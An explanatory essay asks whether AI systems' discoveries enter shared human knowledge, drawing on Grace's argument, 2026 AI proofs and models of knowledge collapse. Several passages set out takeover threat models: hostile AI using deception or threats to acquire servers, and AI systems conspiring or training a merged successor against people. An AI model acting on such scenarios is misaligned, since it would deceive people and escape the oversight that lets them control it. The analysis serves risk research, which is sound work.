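A company whose AI systems made discoveries faster than people do could publish the discoveries, sell them or keep them to itself. Katja Grace argued in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts that AI systems moderately more capable than people would mostly do work that others buy and use, so their discoveries would join people's shared stock of knowledge. She was questioning the common worry that AI systems only slightly cleverer than the cleverest person could soon overpower humanity. Her argument also gives a reason to expect AI systems to join human learning networks without anyone planning it.

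### Alice, Bob and the household

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of ordinary intelligence living today. Fetching one pot of water could cost Alice a whole day's hard work, whereas Bob can buy drinks shipped from overseas, along with furniture, electronics and information. Intelligence probably produced much of what Bob has, but it was the intelligence of Alice and the people who lived between her time and his, not Bob's own. Bob's society also coordinates better. Alice might attend an occasional gathering of several tribes, while Bob has banks and can instantly message people anywhere in the world.

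Today's geniuses live much like Bob. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. That lets them buy somewhat more of what everyone else can buy, but not the technology of the next century.

Her argument has four premises:

1. People owe most of their power to their connection with a society that shares and saves discoveries.
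2. What anyone gets from a society depends on their role, relationships and rights, and this will also be true of AI systems.
3. A single system somewhat more intelligent than a person adds little compared with what a whole society produces.
4. Such a system therefore gains more by selling its work, and so buying a share of what everyone else has made, than by building up private knowledge.

Grace concludes that a moderately superhuman AI system would probably contribute to the shared stock of knowledge. She sees no more reason for it to build a competing stock than for a household today to build its own instead of going out to work.

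The first premise summarizes the cultural account, but the evidence for that account does not show how much a far more intelligent learner could do with the same inherited knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from the human stock of knowledge and at coordinating. She accepts that this could make them even stronger competitors than their individual intelligence suggests. A system that is good at using what people know has more to lose by cutting itself off from them. But a group of systems that coordinate well needs fewer members to match a human society, which makes the third premise less certain.

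### Borrowed rights

A person's power depends on whether they have a job, whether people listen to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. Grace points out that people may not give AI systems the same opportunities. A system without legal rights is at a disadvantage in business and politics, however clever it is. Nobody can reliably check what an AI system values, so an employer may also distrust it and prefer a person with simpler tools, even when the system would do the job just as well.

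These limits matter much less when a company acts on what its AI system discovers. The system that studied the bean fungus could not rent a field, but its developer could, and would also have a bank account, a laboratory and lawyers. Denying rights to AI systems therefore restricts what they can do for themselves more than it restricts how their owners can use them.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, describes how even hostile AI systems might get around such limits. They could use promises, deception or threats to get people to rent property and servers for them, and everything would officially belong to humans. This scenario is speculative, and each human ally would be one more person who might go to the police.

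### One system or a company full of copies

Grace supports the third premise with the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She reckons that someone who expects one system slightly cleverer than a person to design better weapons than such a project did is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

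In a footnote she allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI system to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has done something that all of humanity could not. AI systems reached this point in mathematics in 2026. Their developers made the proofs public, so surpassing everyone in a field doesn't always lead to secrecy. But a proof, unlike most inventions, brings prestige when published and is hard to make money from.

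A more general problem is that a developer could run many systems at once. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times as many workers as Intel or Google had, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and takes far more computing power to train than to run.

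Several hundred million copies would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers by thousands to one. But many of those workers built and ran factories, which software cannot do without machines to control. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also questions whether people could manage so many new workers arriving within about a year, and whether they would be useful outside certain industries. Even if only one copy in a thousand did useful research, the company would still have hundreds of thousands of researchers, far too many to compare it to a household.

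Grace's argument allows for this. She says we should expect only something on the scale of a society to match a society's achievements, and she leaves open how much AI labour there would be in total. All AI systems together probably could not take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

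A corporation is a closer comparison than a household. Grace uses corporations to make a different point, that they too are powerful and pursue goals, yet people do not generally expect them to end civilisation. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that a corporation has relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) A company that could copy its workers would have fewer of these problems.

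The household comparison also leaves out that corporations can sell products while keeping trade secrets, and still read what everyone else publishes. A company can therefore use both its private discoveries and the shared stock of knowledge.

A hypothetical example shows when this would be worthwhile. Suppose a field makes 100 units of progress in a year, and the company makes some share of that progress and keeps its results secret.

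| Company's share of the research | What everyone else has | What the company has if it can read their results | What the company has if they stop sharing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 90 |

At 1%, secrecy gives the company a lead of one unit, and it would lose almost everything if others stopped sharing with it in return. This is roughly the position of Grace's household. At 90%, the company has ten times as much as everyone else and hardly needs their results. Real discoveries are harder to add up, since they build on one another and rivals often make the same ones. But the table suggests that the case for sharing depends less on how clever each AI system is than on how much of the world's research one owner controls.

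Secrecy is also more valuable in some fields than in others. Grace notes that many things leave little room for improvement. Forks, for example, may already be 95% as good as they can be. But in a contest, even a small lead can be valuable. A company whose AI systems designed a better fork would sell it, but if they found a better way to trade shares, the company would probably keep it secret, because the method would stop working once everyone used it.

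### What AI companies sold and kept in 2026

The AI market in 2026 partly fits Grace's prediction. In June, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Customers paid $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it produced, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. Anyone willing to pay could use one of the strongest models in the world on their own problems.

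However, Anthropic limited access to some of the model's capabilities. According to the system card, which describes the model and its risks, the company released one model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected partners. TechSpot reports that Anthropic did the same with the next version, offering Mythos 5.1 only to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations.

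Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests to a weaker model. Some concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, where the answers could help someone cause harm. Others concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Competitors can use distillation to acquire a model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them, so restricting it protects Anthropic's business as well as the public.

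The company also keeps most of its know-how about building models private. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A customer can use Fable 5 extensively and still learn very little about how to build a similar model.

AI companies also use their strongest models for their own research. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Anthropic's in-house protein designers said Mythos 5 made parts of drug design ten times faster. Some of what companies learn this way may stay private, but they have to describe a drug publicly to patent it and show regulators trial results to sell it.

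OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it, built new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. The company kept the model internal, at least for a time, but published some of what it had learned about the failures.

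The companies sell a lot of AI work, hold back some abilities for safety and keep many of their methods secret. Their employees can still learn these methods and pass them on, so the secrecy doesn't amount to separation.

Sales alone don't show which relation AI systems have with people. In the invented case of separation, farmers received the agents' clean seed but not the knowledge behind it. Grace's fourth premise gives a reason to expect AI companies to sell what their systems produce, but much less reason to expect them to sell it in a form that anyone can learn from.

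Anthropic's customers saw this difference when the company temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers who had asked the model to explain its methods could keep using those methods, while those who had only collected answers had to wait or find another supplier.

### Workers without wages

A household sells its labour because it keeps the wages. Grace expects that people will own AI systems and generally will not pay them, since the systems will not need pay to do the work they were trained for. The money they earn, and the power that comes with it, would then go to their owners. She considers this a severe disadvantage for AI systems that might want power of their own.

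It also weakens the comparison with a household. If an AI system has no aims beyond its task, its owner decides whether to sell its work or keep it. The fourth premise then depends on what is profitable for the owner, and Anthropic evidently finds it profitable to sell answers and keep methods.

If the system does have goals of its own, selling its work does not advance them unless the work itself happens to help. Grace gives the example of a system that writes advertisements and words them so that they also slightly further its own goals. Such a system would have little money to build a private stock of knowledge, but it would also have little reason to prefer honest work, since it would earn nothing either way.

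Paying AI systems could give them a reason to cooperate. A system with savings would benefit from laws that protect property, including people's property, because a rule that let AI systems seize human wealth might also let them seize each other's. But Grace notes that wages could also allow AI systems to gain power in the long run. It is therefore hard to give AI systems a household's reasons for working without also letting them accumulate wealth, and a system that worked day and night could accumulate a lot.

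### The reply that capability will keep rising

Jenner and Treutlein answer these points together. They argue that even if a slightly superhuman system could not overpower humanity, people will keep building more capable ones, and some will eventually reach whatever level of ability is needed to do so.

They expect this partly because people want to do very difficult things, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes easy goals harder. An AI system that placed advertisements well might be enough to win an election, but if the other party got one too, each would need a better system to win the next election.

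Jenner and Treutlein agree that people probably won't build a system they know will cause a disaster, but they worry that people won't know. Developers might fail to notice that results were getting worse, or a safety method might work well until systems reached a certain level of ability and then suddenly fail.

Their reply is about power, but it also applies to knowledge. Grace's third premise is true only while each AI system, or each owner's collection of systems, is small compared with the rest of society. If capability keeps rising and the systems belong to a few companies, the premise will eventually become false, and Grace's reason for expecting those companies to share their knowledge will no longer hold. They might still share it rather than build a separate stock. A company that did 90% of the world's research might publish it out of generosity, for prestige or because a government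 required it to.

A commenter on the reply objected that the ability needed to overpower humanity also rises, because people get better at controlling AI systems with experience and can use some systems to keep others in check. The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful over the centuries, and Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with only 168 men. Yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city. Military coups require many people to cooperate, and they often fail because it is hard to trust fellow plotters who are already breaking their promises to everyone else.

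The commenter concluded that the main question was whether AI systems would conspire with one another by default. Copies of one model have much in common, but conspiring in secret is still difficult. It is therefore unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer.

One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well. He thought AI systems would become fairly likely to conspire at some point, but he also had two other worries. People might gradually lose control of an economy they still owned on paper. Progress might also be very rapid, in which case he thought AI systems were very unlikely to keep working within human society indefinitely. The chance of rapid progress therefore limits how much Grace's argument can reassure anyone. If that chance is 30%, for example, the argument can offer reassurance about at most the other 70%.

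The commenter accepted that AI systems would have little reason to stay within human institutions if they could outgrow those institutions faster than society could adapt. He doubted that this would happen in less than about six months, but worried that society might be too slow to adapt even given several years.

It is uncertain how easily AI systems could cooperate against people. Two systems with different goals might agree to train a successor that pursued a mixture of both, which human plotters cannot do. But they would need to be sure the successor had the intended goals, and human developers cannot yet be sure of this with the systems they train. If AI systems' ability to cooperate improved only gradually, people would probably see small conspiracies before large ones and have some chance to respond.

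### When the argument would hold

Gradual progress helps Grace's argument because it limits the advantage of secrecy. She points out that an AI system should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, not people working unaided. If a company's private models are three months ahead of the ones it sells, its customers are never far behind. But if research became ten times faster, the same three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

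The argument also depends on AI systems having many competing owners. No company then does enough of the research to manage without the others, and rivals may soon discover whatever a company hides. Buyers can also choose a supplier that explains its results. But competition also gives each company a reason to hide how it builds its models. Having many owners would help much less if their AI systems cooperated more closely with one another than with the people who owned them.

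Finally, AI companies must continue to depend on human institutions. A company that needs permission to sell a seed treatment may have to tell a government agency what the treatment contains and show that it works. The company also needs willing buyers, and some farmers will ask questions. If the company came to own the fields, the machinery and the shops, it could use the treatment on its own beans without explaining it to farmers.

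## When humans learn what AI has discovered

A company that explains its new bean treatment adds to what people know only if farmers can learn the treatment and pass it on. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues offer a framework for studying such cases, based on the idea that culture changes through variation (new ideas arise), transmission (people spread them) and selection (some last while others disappear). Between 1300 and 1600, for example, gunpowder from China gave Europeans a new way to fight, the printing press gave them a new way to spread ideas, and a revived interest in Classical art changed which ideas they valued.

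AI systems can affect all three processes. Image generators produce new combinations, such as an avocado-shaped armchair. Chatbots pass on knowledge to their users. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and streaming sites, influence which books and songs become popular. People also select among AI systems when they switch from one chatbot to another.

### An experiment with machine teachers

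The framework does not predict whether people will keep a particular discovery. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn a strategy from machines and preserve it after the machines had gone. They recruited 1,155 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to play an online game. In each round, players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links, gaining or losing points on each link they followed. They could see only the links leading out of nodes they had already visited.

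A cautious player who avoids losses can find links worth 200 points and go back and forth between them. The best strategy is to accept three losses of 50 points first, because they lead to links worth 400. The highest possible scores are:

cautious strategy: 10 × 200 = 2,000

best strategy: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The machine players learned by trial and error, and found the best strategy after practising on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. People practised on six networks in the same time. Over those six attempts, they became even more inclined to avoid losses, and one wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

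The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human.

From the second generation on, each player tried two networks alone and then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation. The player chose one of the five as a teacher, without knowing which were machines. On each of four networks, the player watched the teacher's moves, repeated them and then tried the network unaided. Finally, the player solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

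Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the best strategy to the end. In the other six, people learned it from the machines but a later generation lost it.

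Players in the mixed populations outscored those in the human-only populations by about 405 points per network in the second generation and about 229 in the fifth. Brinkmann and colleagues used a generous measure of the strategy's survival, counting a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points.

Many players understood what they had copied. After learning from a teacher, about 40% of players in the mixed populations described the strategy in writing, compared with 2% in the human-only populations. Only the researchers saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread through demonstrations alone. Players could not succeed by memorising a route, because nobody saw the same network twice.

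### What a discovery needs in order to last

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change human culture if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn and teach it, and can see that it works better than what they already do.

Perhaps few discoveries meet all three conditions. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help from machines, and they could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers had to design a game that fell between these extremes. The nine successes out of 15 are therefore evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but we can't use that rate to estimate how often they will.

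The researchers also simulated 20 generations of 20 learners. Each person made ten attempts to find a strategy, and about 1% of all attempts were aimed at the better one. If such an attempt succeeded one time in 1,000, the chance that any of the 400 people would find the better strategy would be about 4%. A machine that made 100,000 attempts, half of them aimed at the better strategy, would be almost certain to find it. But the strategy disappeared from the population if it was too hard to copy, or if random variation in scores hid who was doing well.

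A rough calculation shows why the real populations sometimes lost the strategy. Each learner saw the scores of five of the eight players in the previous generation, so each player was visible to five learners on average. Suppose only one expert is left, everyone who sees her score chooses her, and 40% of them learn the strategy. She will have two successors on average, but there is about a 10% chance that she will have none. A large population is safer because it is unlikely to depend on a single expert.

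### What the game leaves out

The winning strategy fits in one sentence, and each player's score showed immediately how well it worked. Farmers rarely get such quick and clear feedback on a new seed treatment. The game also had a maximum score, so people could not improve on the machines' strategy.

More importantly, the machines were present only in the first generation. Players could not ask a machine for the next move, so they had to learn the strategy to score well. Outside the laboratory, an AI system usually remains available after it makes a discovery, and people can keep using its answers without learning how to produce them. The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not that they will make the effort while the machine is still available.

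### Go and chess players

Professional Go players also have to choose their own moves during a match, so they have a reason to learn from AI. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a program similar to AlphaGo's successor to rate the moves of professional players since 1950. Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Machine culture* that move quality barely improved until 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. The ratings are a reasonable guide to good play because such programs play better than any person, although players could have raised their ratings simply by imitating the programs.

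Players also began to make moves that differed both from earlier human moves and from AlphaGo's. This is good evidence of joining, because people adopted a machine's discoveries and added some of their own. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from studying AlphaGo's games and how much from practising with other programs that appeared later.

Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game without human examples. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, grandmasters could apply selected concepts after seeing only a few examples of AlphaZero's play. Schut's team used other AI systems to help choose which concepts to teach, reasoning that people may also be able to learn a concept that one AI system can teach another. Grandmasters are among the world's best-prepared chess learners, so their success does not show that ordinary players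 could learn the same concepts.

### Picking up ChatGPT's words

Far more people have picked up words from ChatGPT than strategies from AlphaZero. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first had ChatGPT edit human-written texts to measure which words it favoured. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. In the July 2026 version of the study, they then looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to exclude scripted speech.

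To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than estimated in science and technology podcasts. It was about 30% more common than estimated in education and business podcasts, but slightly less common in sports podcasts.

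Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the estimate, at about the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common.

Podcast speakers could have picked up these words from each other or from articles written with AI. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So a short conversation with a chatbot can change someone's choice of words, at least for a few minutes.

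These findings show that a habit can pass from a machine to people and spread. They do not show a gain in knowledge, because someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" can't do anything new. The words spread as first names do, without getting any better. The Go players and the people in the network game, however, performed better without a machine's help and applied what they had learned to new situations. Counting how many people copy an AI system would not reveal this difference. Widespread copying can also reduce variety.

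### Using AlphaFold without learning its skill

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. A biologist can use the predicted shape to design an experiment and publish the results. But Brinkmann and colleagues write that AlphaFold has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, unlike AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which did so for their games. They classify it as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve.

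That classification applies to AlphaFold's skill but not to its results. If the program became unavailable, biologists would still have the protein shapes they had saved and what they had learned from using them, but they would have to go back to slower laboratory methods for new proteins. AlphaFold's developers have published a description of how it works, so other people could build a similar system. AlphaFold has therefore joined the human network as an instrument that people can use, teach others to use and rebuild, although they cannot do in their heads what it does.

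### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof is supposed to give people more than a result to use. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

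Dozens of people ran the code, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true. This is already useful, because the many theorems they had proved by assuming it now hold unconditionally.

Checking a proof in Lean does not show people why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A Lean proof contains every step but does little to show which ones matter.

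Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge had let the proof grow because he did not think he could produce anything readable anyway.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a version meant to be more readable, which was about four times as long, at roughly 300,000 lines.

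In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked both the original and the compact version and found no errors. He has also used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary mathematics. By 22 November, the draft was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a certain sum over powers of primes, but does not yet prove that inequality. The draft reduces the inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proves, and takes some results from the Lean code. It does work through the simplest case in full.

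The guide outlines the argument for mathematicians, with gaps they can try to fill. They are also learning about the proof from one another. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge for a talk by the mathematician Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, it is too early to conclude that people cannot understand the proof.

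### What mathematicians have learned from the 2026 proofs

Mathematicians have made more progress with a related proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked out how the proof works. They found that it needed no new concepts but revealed hidden connections between old ones. They had expected a proof to require new ideas, so they learned something about what the existing ideas could do.

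These experts were well placed to learn because the proof relied partly on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. How easily people can learn a discovery depends partly on what they already know.

A second proof from the same release was harder to read. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard for computers to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had spent years working towards a proof. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also found that its citations were often irrelevant and its central construction was unlike any she knew. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

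Moshkovitz commented on the evening of the release, and she thought there might also be a more natural proof. Her experience still suggests that AI systems can help people understand what other AI systems have discovered. This help is most valuable if people learn the argument well enough to explain it to one another and answer colleagues' questions without going back to the model.

AI has also corrected a mistake in human knowledge. An influential 1996 paper had said that a certain mathematical object could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI system found one, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. One of them expects his colleagues to generalise the new construction into a "little bit of a zoo" of related objects. If they do, they will be building on an AI discovery much as the Go players did.

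By contrast, De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs do not qualify. But experts have understood the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and computer checks have established that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It is more useful to call both of them proofs and ask separately how much people have learned from each.

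The mathematician Terence Tao argues that his field should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a proof, checking it and finding its best version. McBurnett quotes Tao as saying that a result should be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". This work would determine how much of what AI discovers becomes part of human mathematics, but mathematicians' careers have depended more on proving things first.

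In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to ask what they will make happen in mathematics. He objects to asking what will happen to it, because that question treats them as spectators. Even if AI systems produce most proofs, people could still decide which questions deserve attention and which answers are worth the effort of understanding.

### Credit for earlier human work

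The 2026 proofs also caused disputes about credit. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relied on.

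An earlier dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. That dispute was about whether OpenAI had taken up an idea from rivals, while the Yang–Mills committee was concerned with how the proof acknowledged its sources.

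An AI proof that doesn't credit its sources is harder to learn from, because citations lead readers to the papers and people that can explain its ideas. Missing credit also gives mathematicians less reason to share new methods. A mathematician who expects an AI company to use her unfinished work without acknowledgement may keep it to herself.

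## How reliance on AI could weaken human learning

When an AI system gives people a good answer, they no longer need to ask a colleague or work it out themselves, so they can stop learning from one another without meaning to. Three models describe what a population could lose as a result. Fewer people may check whether old knowledge still holds, private learning may stop adding to public knowledge, and learners may become too alike for any of them to surpass their teachers.

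### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that easy copying does not necessarily make a population more successful on average. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, and the earlier example in which imitation spread until imitators did no better than people who worked things out alone is a version of it. Copiers discover nothing new, so their information becomes more outdated as their numbers grow.

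*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where one behaviour works best. At each step, there is a 1% chance that the world changes and a different behaviour becomes the right one. Someone who investigates alone finds the right behaviour about 63% of the time, after allowing for a penalty for trying. People with the right behaviour are more likely to survive (93% against 85%), and newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning. When everyone learns alone, about 58% have the right behaviour in the long run.

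In this version of the model, the AI system learns from everybody at once. After each step, its chance of giving the right answer is set to the share of people who already have it. Asking it takes no effort, so many people do. In the long run, still only about 58% of people have the right behaviour, and making the AI easier to ask or more reliable relative to another person does not change this. The AI therefore brings the population no lasting benefit or harm.

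Collins and colleagues then tried some remedies. Making the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone reduced their reliance on it but left the average where it was. It helped more if people looked at the AI's answer and investigated for themselves when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and a person working alone succeeds 63% of the time. If she can recognise every wrong answer, her chance of ending up right is:

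1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 85%

The benefit was smaller when the world changed quickly. It also depends on whether the learner can recognise a wrong answer, which may be the hardest part.

The paradox depends on the assumption that the AI knows only what people know. When Collins and colleagues let the AI investigate the world itself, using few resources and with a high success rate, the population did much better even if nobody checked the answers. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are closer to this version. But when the AI's own investigations often failed, people who trusted it without checking could end up worse off.

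In a final version of the model, using AI makes people worse at learning alone. Each use multiplies a person's chance of succeeding alone by 0.9, so after seven uses it has fallen by about half. If people can learn only from the AI, the population does worse than it did without this loss of skill. If they can also learn from one another, though this takes more resources, they gradually come to prefer human teachers and the population's average performance stays high. This recovery depends on human teachers still being available, whereas in the invented case of the bean farmers, the advisory service had closed by the time the app failed.

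### When private learning feeds public knowledge

A farmer who examines a sick bean plant learns what is wrong in her own field and a little about the disease in general. The general lesson mostly benefits other people, once she has shared it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) base a model on this by-product of private learning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. If an AI system can tell the farmer what is wrong with her plants, she has less reason to examine them, and other people lose the lesson she would have shared.

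In the model, X measures how accurate a community's general knowledge is, and Y measures how accurately a person understands her own situation. Her understanding has three sources:

Y = what she already knows + λe + τ

Here e is the effort she puts into learning, λ is how much each unit of effort teaches her, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. In the simplest version of the model, she succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are good enough. Her expected payoff is then:

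payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − eᵏ/k

G converts accuracy into the chance of being close enough to the truth. The last term is the burden of effort, and because k is greater than 1, each extra unit of effort adds more burden than the one before. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, since a farmer's understanding of their own field is more useful if they know how plant diseases work. Accurate AI advice makes effort less worthwhile because it leaves less to find out.

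The community's general knowledge changes from one group of learners to the next:

next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + Ae))

A is how much people's effort adds to general knowledge, and it is larger when more people pool what they learn. D is how much the world changes, which makes some old knowledge useless.

Suppose D is 0.1, general knowledge X is 5, and people's learning adds 5. The next X is 1/(0.1 + 1/10) = 5, so general knowledge stays level. If AI advice reduces what people add from 5 to 3, the next X is about 4.4. X would settle at about 4.2 if people kept adding 3. But learning is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, so people make less effort and X falls further.

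Whether general knowledge stops falling depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for learning. Economists call this an elasticity, and here it is ε = 1/(k − 1). If ε is 4, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When ε is greater than 4, general knowledge can collapse to zero.

This threshold comes from what happens when little general knowledge, X, is left. The effort needed to keep X steady is then proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of what it was. With ε = 2, people still make half their previous effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With ε = 6, they make only an eighth, so knowledge continues to shrink.

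| How strongly effort responds | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| ε below 4 | Any level | Settles at a lower level as AI gets more accurate |
| ε above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if there was enough to begin with, otherwise collapses |
| ε above 4 | Above the threshold | Collapses, however much there was to begin with |

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person is right to put less effort into learning because the AI's advice improves her decisions. The harm falls on later learners, who inherit less general knowledge. The researchers find that, for some parameter values, people's long-run welfare rises as AI becomes more accurate, up to a point, and then falls.

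They propose two remedies. The first is to give people better ways to share what they learn, which in the model always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. The second is for a regulator to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random errors to it. If general knowledge is already low but people could still rebuild it, the regulator would first block the advice completely, then allow it up to the level of accuracy that is best in the long run.

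Deliberately making advice worse would be hard to defend to a patient who needed a diagnosis that day. A regulator would also have little room for error, because in very large communities where a collapse is possible, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes the collapse.

The basic model leaves out general knowledge supplied by AI, even though a farmer can ask a chatbot how fungi spread. In one extension, AI also helps pool what people learn, but general knowledge still dwindles as AI advice becomes very accurate, unless the pooling improves quickly enough. In another, AI produces some general knowledge itself, as it can in games and formal proofs, and knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. If AI produced enough, the public stock of knowledge could even grow while people contributed less and less.

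The paper is theoretical and does not estimate ε from data. It suggests that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic, which would make a collapse less likely in medicine than in fields where people can stop learning at any time.

### Using AI as a substitute or a complement

AI could also slow cultural change by making people's work more alike. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* compares people who use AI as a substitute for their own work, by asking for a finished essay, with people who use it as a complement, by asking for suggestions and then writing the essay themselves.

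The paper builds on Henrich's population-size formula, in which learners copy the best person, typically fall short by α, and differ from one another by an amount that depends on β. In its main example, substitution halves both numbers, while complement use cuts α by 20% and β by only 5%. The effect can be illustrated with a difficult skill (α = 7 and β = 1) in a group of 1,000:

| | α | β | How far the average learner ends up below the teacher | Change in average skill per generation |
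|---|---|---|---|---|
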